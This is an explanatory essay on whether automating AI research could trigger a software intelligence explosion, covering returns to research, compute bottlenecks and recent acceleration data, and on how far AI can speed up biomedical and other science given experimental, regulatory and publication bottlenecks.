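In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared how fast several fields improved with how much research that took. In their best-known example, Moore's law, keeping up the two-year doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they calculated that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

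This looks like a complexity brake, though a much weaker one than Eroom's law in drug research. But the same figures show very high returns to research, the improvement in a field's output for each doubling of effort. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of output.

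Other fields, such as optics and materials science, contributed to this progress, so five is probably too high. Even so, a field can need far more researchers for each step and still improve much faster than its workforce grows.

### When progress supplies its own researchers

Economists who study AI use a number called *r* for these returns:

*r* = doublings of software efficiency / doublings of cumulative research effort

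Software efficiency is how much a model can do with a given amount of computing. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far. If AI did all the research, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the field has done 1 unit of research so far. Doubling efficiency then takes two doublings of cumulative research, so the total has to rise to 4, then 16, then 64. The new research needed at each step is:

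4 − 1 = 3

16 − 4 = 12

64 − 16 = 48

If the AI researchers start out doing 3 units of work a year, they do 6 a year after their workforce first doubles and 12 after it doubles again. Each step requires four times as much work as the one before, so the three steps take one year, two years and four years.

If *r* is 2, the work needed grows by only about 1.4 times at each step, so the doubled workforce finishes it sooner.

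| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The pattern in the last column cannot continue forever, because it would fit an infinite number of doublings into about 41 months. At some point *r* would have to fall, and nobody knows how far software could improve before that happened.

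### Forethought's estimates

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a detailed attempt to determine which column AI is in. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean progress that keeps accelerating through better software, with no additional chips. The study collected estimates of how quickly software efficiency has doubled.

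| Software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 16 months |
| Language translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go, training | 4 months |
| Language models, training | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Language models, running cost | 3.6 months |

The last figure overstates the speed of software progress because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The training figure for language models leaves out improvements made after the main training run, which can be large. Forethought settled on about six months for both. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates for language models, which range from six to eight months.

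AI may not be typical of software. Forethought also cites an analysis of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the types studied had hardly improved over several decades on very large datasets.

If efficiency doubles every six months, *r* is above 1 when research effort takes longer than that to double. Forethought concluded that it probably does. In follow-up modelling the same year, it used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it takes 39% less, and at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long. The range therefore includes both an explosion and a rapid slowdown.

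Research effort is probably harder to measure than efficiency. Forethought used the number of human researchers as its measure, but a hundred new recruits may add less than ten experienced people, and headcount doesn't capture that the companies were also buying far more chips.

### Naam and Thorstad

In these terms, Ramez Naam's argument that designing minds gets disproportionately harder is a claim that *r* is below 1. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, as in his example, *r* is 0.5, and if it rises with the cube, *r* is about 0.33. In a follow-up post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Naam concluded from a spreadsheet by one of his readers, Paul Baumbart, that almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence prevents a runaway.

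Naam's mathematics is fine, but he chose the exponent by analogy with other problems, such as simulating molecules, rather than by measuring how hard it is to improve AI. Gwern also objects that Naam held computing power fixed, and hints that even an AI limited to a few dozen doublings would matter a great deal.

Progress can go a long way before it slows down. Suppose efficiency doubles every six months when people do the research, and AI then multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling takes about 0.6 months. If *r* is only 0.5, the following three take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months. Efficiency therefore improves 16-fold in nine months, which would have taken two years at the old pace. The fifth doubling, at 9.6 months, is the first to take longer than doublings did before automation.

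In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued more broadly against the idea that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require fast growth to continue for a long time, and he gave several reasons to expect it to stop. Ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed. A process with many parts moves only as fast as its slowest part, and chips and energy are limited. Capability also often rises much more slowly than the resources put into it. Chess programs, for example, needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate.

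Estimates of *r* already allow for ideas getting harder to find, since they are based on how much effort past progress took. The chess example depends partly on the choice of scale. Each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so progress that is linear in rating points is exponential in odds. The choice of scale is also a problem for Thorstad's opponents, because an *r* above 1 means that efficiency accelerates, and nobody has a good way to convert a thousandfold gain in efficiency into an amount of intelligence.

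Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer, because a few years of data cannot show that growth would continue through another ten or twenty doublings.

### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

A million AI researchers might have a million ideas, but the company could test only as many as its chips allowed. This limit is called the compute bottleneck ("compute" means computing power). How serious it is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

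The elasticity of substitution measures how easily companies can replace researchers with chips, or chips with researchers. Economists estimate it from how companies respond when prices change. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of chips, and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. At zero, companies need the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

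The table shows how much total research effort rises if the number of researchers grows but the number of chips does not. The figures come from a standard formula, on the assumption that researchers and chips matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | About 3,200 |

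The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's rule with half the work fixed. No number of researchers can more than double the effort.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using the staff and computing power of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Comparing researchers with total research compute gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make the bottleneck mild. To allow for the growing size of the leading models, they then counted how many experiments near that size the chips could run. The estimate fell to −0.10, in effect zero, which would make the bottleneck absolute. With four companies and ten years of data, neither figure is very reliable, but the gap between them comes mainly from different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at full size.

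Some ideas work better at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer made training about 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, gives a gain of about 91 times. A small experiment would have shown that the Transformer was better, but not how much better it would be at larger scales, and it might miss an idea with a smaller benefit.

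This also affects *r*. Companies have found new methods and then used them in ever larger training runs, which makes the methods look better than they would have with a fixed number of chips. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, thinks the error is small (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In his hypothetical example, a company calculates that a year of new methods made training about 3.3 times as efficient, but it would have found 2.5 times if it had tested them at the previous year's scale.

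A gain of 3.3 times is 1.74 doublings, and a gain of 2.5 times is 1.32, or 24% fewer. Cutting *r* by the same 24% would reduce it from 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, but with a central estimate so close to 1, even a modest bias could change the answer.

Training time is another obstacle. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can produce only four generations a year. Forethought replies that a company could shorten training by making it more efficient. With a tenfold gain, it could train a model of the same size in nine days. It could also improve a finished model through better prompts, better tools and further training. These workarounds are plausible, but a company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten training runs cannot also use them to train more capable models.

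### What OpenAI's agents can finish

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish data on how much of their own research AI does, so researchers no longer had to rely only on models of the future. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

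These figures measure success only on tasks that people chose to delegate to agents. As a rough guide, if the 46% had been a share of all research labour and had taken no human time, the same researchers could have done about 1.9 times as much work (1 / 0.54). The equivalent figure for March is 1.3 times. This is not a strict limit, because agents can also take on work that people would never have had time for.

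The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail on what people still do. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, but someone had to step in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments each than ever before, but the company also had many more chips, so the increase may not be due to the agents.

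OpenAI expects compute to become a bigger constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. Its data include a small natural experiment. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

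Speeding up individual tasks can speed up overall progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured progress more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

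METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier level, which is the lower estimate, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. The 1.8 figure is well above what some experts had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

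Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only once, in late 2025, which may be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this. Three of its four measures of AI capability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts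 and no outside tools, did not.

This is a serious objection, and METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The next year or two should help distinguish the explanations, because a new training method would raise Anthropic's pace once, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising it.

If METR is right about the cause, its finding is evidence against the most extreme version of the compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress sped up although growth in training compute did not. But Davidson still finds it plausible that chips will cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. He considers the METR findings evidence for accelerating progress but thinks "it could still go either way".

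### OpenAI's falling loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does this before any further training. Loss is useful because it can still show improvement when models solve nearly all of a benchmark and their scores can barely rise. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in November (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

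Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, tested on text from OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

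Sevenfold faster improvement in loss does not mean sevenfold faster progress in AI. Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss hardly changed in the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable.

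Loss also cannot show why progress sped up. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, on far more chips. The steep fall in loss would then be a one-off recovery, with little help from AI. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described the model released around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Mowshowitz adds that the test set was small and that a change in how OpenAI's models split up text may have distorted the older scores.

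General capability indexes do not show the same sharp break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, a difference that loss does not measure.

### Better algorithms and more chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates were usually too high.

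This is evidence that ideas have not run out, and it makes it harder to attribute recent gains to larger training runs alone. But Kaplan was describing the cost of training models, which excludes the chips Anthropic used for experiments to find the better algorithms. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could train a record-breaking model cheaply and still need thousands of expensive trials to discover the next one.

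So far, AI research has not slowed in the way the complexity brake predicts. But companies' spending on researchers and chips has also grown enormously, and rising effort can sustain progress for a long time while returns fall, as it did with Moore's law. Davidson's proposed comparison would help show whether this is happening in AI. Companies would retrain models using their newest methods but only the previous year's computing power, and publish how much of the gain remained.

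## How researchers estimate the bottlenecks

METR could examine Anthropic's internal records to judge how fast AI research was moving. Nobody has comparable records for most other sciences, so researchers estimate AI's effect less directly. They time the steps of a typical project, survey scientists, run trials, build economic models or collect forecasts. Their estimates range from no extra papers to sixteen times the output, partly because some are for the AI of 2026 and others are for a system that does not exist yet.

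### Timing a three-year project

The most explicit estimate for biomedicine comes from Hebenstreit and colleagues in Vienna, who collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications in August 2025. Most were either below 3 or much higher (above 10 for laboratory work and above 50 for thinking). The team assumed that AI could already double the speed of both kinds of work, and that far more capable AI with robots could make thinking 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster.

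The team applied these factors to an imaginary project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months were fixed time, such as waiting for cells or tumours to grow. The two scenarios give:

24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

| Project length in months | Laboratory work as now | 2 times as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
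| Thinking as now | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times as fast | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Doubling the speed of everything except the fixed time makes the project 1.8 times as fast. With the highest speedup factors, the project is ten times as fast and takes 3.6 months, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes. Without robots, making thinking 100 times as fast makes the project only three times as fast.

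The tenfold result depends on the three fixed months, which the team chose for illustration. If nine of the twelve laboratory months were fixed, the project would take 9.4 months and be only 3.8 times as fast.

The 20 factors also vary widely in what they measure and in the evidence behind them. One compares a program that writes a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes with human editors' reports that such an article takes 10 to 40 hours. Another comes from a PhD student who said that an automated laboratory had repeated years of work in a week. Three come from a single protein-engineering study. One of these compares the six months the project took with the six to twelve it would normally take, and the other two are the study's estimates of what better planning and non-stop operation could achieve. Some of the laboratory factors measure how many experiments a robot runs in parallel rather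 than how quickly each one finishes.

One company that runs a robotic laboratory claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures, in which the time to publication fell only from 1.96 years to one year, a factor of 2.

The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. Hebenstreit and colleagues credit Insilico with a more than threefold speedup for finding rentosertib in 18 months, because they assume the usual time is at least five to six years. Insilico's own figure for the usual time is two and a half to four years, which makes 18 months 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast.

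These problems mostly make the estimate too high, but one omission lowers it. The team assumed that scientists would keep doing the same experiments. If AI could replace some of them with simulations, or reduce the number needed by choosing them better, the fixed time would shrink as well.

### What eight biomedical researchers doubted

The Vienna team asked eight researchers who had led published projects whether the highest factors would have been realistic for their own work. Those projects lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary project.

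| Task | Average months | Factor too high | Plausible | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing existing knowledge | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Forming hypotheses | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Designing experiments | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Analysing data | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Interpreting results | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
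| Publishing it | 14 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The eight researchers found a 100-fold speedup much easier to believe for paperwork and writing than for hypotheses or experimental design. They also rated twelve possible limits on the gain. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a "moderate" limit, including four who called it major and two who called it crucial. They disagreed about biological waiting time, which three called crucial and two called minor or insignificant.

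Eight people is a very small sample, and the team showed them the published speedups before asking for their views, which may have influenced the answers. One respondent expected to be wrong about most of the estimates. That person's project had spent 12 months optimising the wrong thing, a kind of delay the formula leaves out. A better AI might have spotted the mistake, but a laboratory running around the clock could also have spent money on the wrong goal faster.

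The study counts everything except running experiments as thinking, even publication, which is mostly waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one estimate that peer review takes 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours per round. If the highest speedup factors applied and a quarter of laboratory time stayed fixed, the average 72-month project would take about 6 months. If publication still took 14 months, the project would take about 20, and the speedup would fall from twelvefold to less than fourfold. Slow journals may delay the field less than this, because other scientists can often read a preprint first.

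This classification also explains why some biologists expect so little from AI. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so doing them 100 times faster would save less than 5% of the time. Those two tasks took about 9% of the time in the eight researchers' projects. The Vienna study's much larger gains come mostly from data analysis, writing and publishing, so AI would have to speed up those later steps to shorten a project substantially.

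Blekhman also points out that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, a delay the Vienna study leaves out. Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own facility for animal experiments, obtained approval for protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

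### What working scientists report

Surveys can show how today's AI affects laboratories. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

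About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. A growing backlog is a good sign that testing is the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas a year and can test 10. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by 30 a year instead of 10, but the laboratory still gets 10 results. The extra ideas help only if researchers use them to choose better experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing by plausibility, cost and how much each result would reduce uncertainty.

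This evidence has limits. A quarter of the scientists reported the opposite trend, and nobody knows how large their backlogs would have been without AI. Many of the study's co-authors work for Google, which sells AI. The scientists estimated the hours saved themselves, and Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that they spend some of that time checking AI's work.

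People can misjudge how much time a tool saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now very out of date, but the misjudgement could still happen. The paper also models a worker who checks too little because they trust the AI too much:

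hidden loss = *κ* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, and *m* is the factor by which the worker over-trusts the AI. If *κ* is 10 minutes, a worker who trusts the AI twice as much as they should loses about 3 minutes. A worker who trusts it ten times as much as they should loses about 67 minutes, while appearing to work faster.

Randomised trials let researchers estimate bottlenecks without relying on impressions. In 2026, Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group over six months, but did not submit or post more papers.

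Six months may be too short for new projects to become papers. The trial's control group also used AI, with 35% using it for data analysis, compared with about 42% of those given Claude Code. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more than those who had not, but productive people may adopt new tools sooner.

Estimates of the current gain from AI seem to shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished result. The Vienna team's factor for single tasks is 2, the hours saved imply a factor of about 1.2, and the trial found a factor of 1.14 for projects started and no gain in papers. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different fields and versions of AI.

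One reason may be that scientists use AI for the tasks it already does well. An Anthropic analysis of 207,049 research sessions found this, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). A Korean summary of the same analysis, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that scientists used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, although the 528 researchers in an accompanying survey rated generating ideas and collecting data as most important. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern in the use of OpenAI's ChatGPT, where reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages.

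### Weak links

Large gains on some tasks can add little overall when an economy's tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled such an economy and argued that growth may depend less on what it does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Charles Jones's later work calls these essential, hard-to-improve tasks weak links.

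Suppose a discovery requires ten tasks, each of which takes one researcher a month. A laboratory with ten researchers then makes one discovery a month. If AI takes over some tasks completely, the researchers can share the rest:

discoveries per month = 10 / number of tasks left to people

Automating five tasks doubles the laboratory's output, and automating eight raises it fivefold. Automating a ninth doubles it again, to ten discoveries a month. Making the AI better at those nine tasks then adds nothing until it can also do the tenth.

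The example also shows that people can move to the slow task, which a list of speedups leaves out. Moving them helps only if the task can use them. If the last task is laboratory work and there is bench space for only two people, the laboratory makes two discoveries a month instead of ten, unless someone pays for more benches.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios of this kind for different fields. According to the Korean summary, today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, or raise it 15 to 16 times if AI did every step that is not physical. In the ten-task example, output doubles when AI does half the work and rises 16-fold when only about 6% is left. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

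Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts. They used a language model to judge which tasks AI could do. This is quick, but the judgments may be wrong in the same direction for many tasks. The researchers also had to assume how well one task can make up for another, which nobody has measured reliably for science. Estimates for AI companies alone ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution.

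Weak-link models fit the history of economic growth fairly well. Codreanu and colleagues cite Charles Jones's observation that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, while machines took over one task after another. But these models can mislead if they keep today's list of tasks fixed. AlphaFold, for example, made X-ray measurements of proteins unnecessary for many purposes, rather than making them faster.

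### Forecasts about AI and forecasts about cures

People who expected slow progress in AI have a poor record. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on past questions, missed by the most, along with the public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and Todd himself was too cautious about the FrontierMath benchmark. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

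Forecasts of medical progress may also be too cautious, but by how much depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to make the rest of a ten-year project 5 times as fast, and it turns out to be 50 times as fast. The larger the part AI cannot speed up, the less this error changes the project's total length.

| Fixed share of the project | Forecast length | Actual length | Forecast too long by a factor of |
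|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 0.2 years | 10 |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6 years | 5.1 years | 1.2 |

A tenfold mistake about AI therefore greatly changes estimates of progress in mathematics but could barely affect the estimate for a long drug trial. It could change the drug estimate more if better AI also raised the share of drugs that work.

Forecasting errors about tools and cures can go in opposite directions. Francis Collins expected the $1,000 genome sixteen years later than it arrived, but expected gene therapy seven years too early. One person's forecasts prove little, but they are a reason not to treat scientific progress as a single quantity that forecasters either overestimate or underestimate.

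Todd's results give a reason to discount some of the Vienna researchers' doubts. Seven of the eight thought AI could not form hypotheses 100 times faster, but that is a judgement about what AI will be able to do, and most people have recently been too cautious in such judgements. Todd's scores give no reason to doubt another objection, that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time.

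There seems to be no comparable scorecard for forecasts of cures, but a survey by OpenAI is one of the closest substitutes. Liao and colleagues report that 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that 250 people imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all expected it sooner with AI. An answer of nine and a half years would count as sooner, so readers can infer almost nothing from the headline figure about how large the gain will be. The survey drew on scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, who may be more optimistic than their colleagues.

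### Measuring the conditions for fast progress

Researchers could score each field on the conditions that Shaywitz lists, rather than forecasting a speedup for science as a whole. Those conditions are relevant data, a clear objective, and feedback that is quick, cheap and trustworthy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

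How quickly a model improves with more data is a better measure of relevant data than the number of terabytes. Shaywitz notes that the same experiment can give different answers in two laboratories, so a large pooled collection may contain little that a model can use. Researchers could train a model on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and test each version on unfamiliar cases. If the error falls by 20% with each doubling of the data, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. At 5% per doubling, it takes about 12,000 times as much, and the field probably needs a different kind of measurement.

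The data should include failures, which scientists often leave out of their papers. *Scaling Science* (Ding 2026) describes a model that learned from records of both failed and successful chemical reactions. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by human experts. Researchers could estimate how many results go unreported in their field by picking completed experiments at random from laboratory records and counting how many of the results other scientists can find two years later.

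An objective is clear if independent experts agree on whether a result is an improvement. Researchers could show experts pairs of results, ask which is better, and correct for the half of all pairs on which two people would agree by guessing:

clarity = (share of pairs on which experts agree − 0.5) / 0.5

Agreement on 95% of pairs gives a score of 0.9, and agreement on 60% gives 0.2. Protein structure would score very highly, because assessors can measure how far each atom is from its true position. Brain simulation would have scored badly in 2009, when Markram and IBM disagreed about what counted as simulating a cat's brain. A clear objective may still be the wrong one, as Pfizer found when it raised patients' HDL.

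The speed of feedback is the time from proposing a test to learning its result, including time in queues. A one-week cell test allows about 520 consecutive rounds in a decade, while a 37-month trial like rentosertib's Phase III allows three. The cost per round determines how many tests a field can afford to run at the same time.

Validity is the hardest condition to measure, both here and for the proxies used in drug research. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggests testing two or three lower-ranked candidates alongside the best ones and comparing how often each group succeeds. This would be cheap in cells and possible in animals, but unethical in patients. For some drug targets, people born with unusual gene variants provide some of the evidence, as they did for PCSK9.

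Researchers should not average these measures into an overall score for a field, because fast, cheap tests that do not predict what happens in patients only lead to wrong answers sooner. Ding gives an example from protein design, where researchers developing the BindCraft program found that a substantial share of the designs that passed a check with AlphaFold 3 were false positives.

The conditions are not yet well tested. Writers drew them partly from successes such as AlphaFold, so they would be expected to fit those successes. AI developers also prefer fields with plenty of data and quick feedback, as Shaywitz observes, so some of the progress there may reflect how much effort they put in. A fairer test would be to score twenty fields on these conditions now, record how much each spends on AI, and compare their progress in five years. Some scores would change during that time, because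 researchers can improve a field's conditions by inventing a better measurement or validating a faster test.
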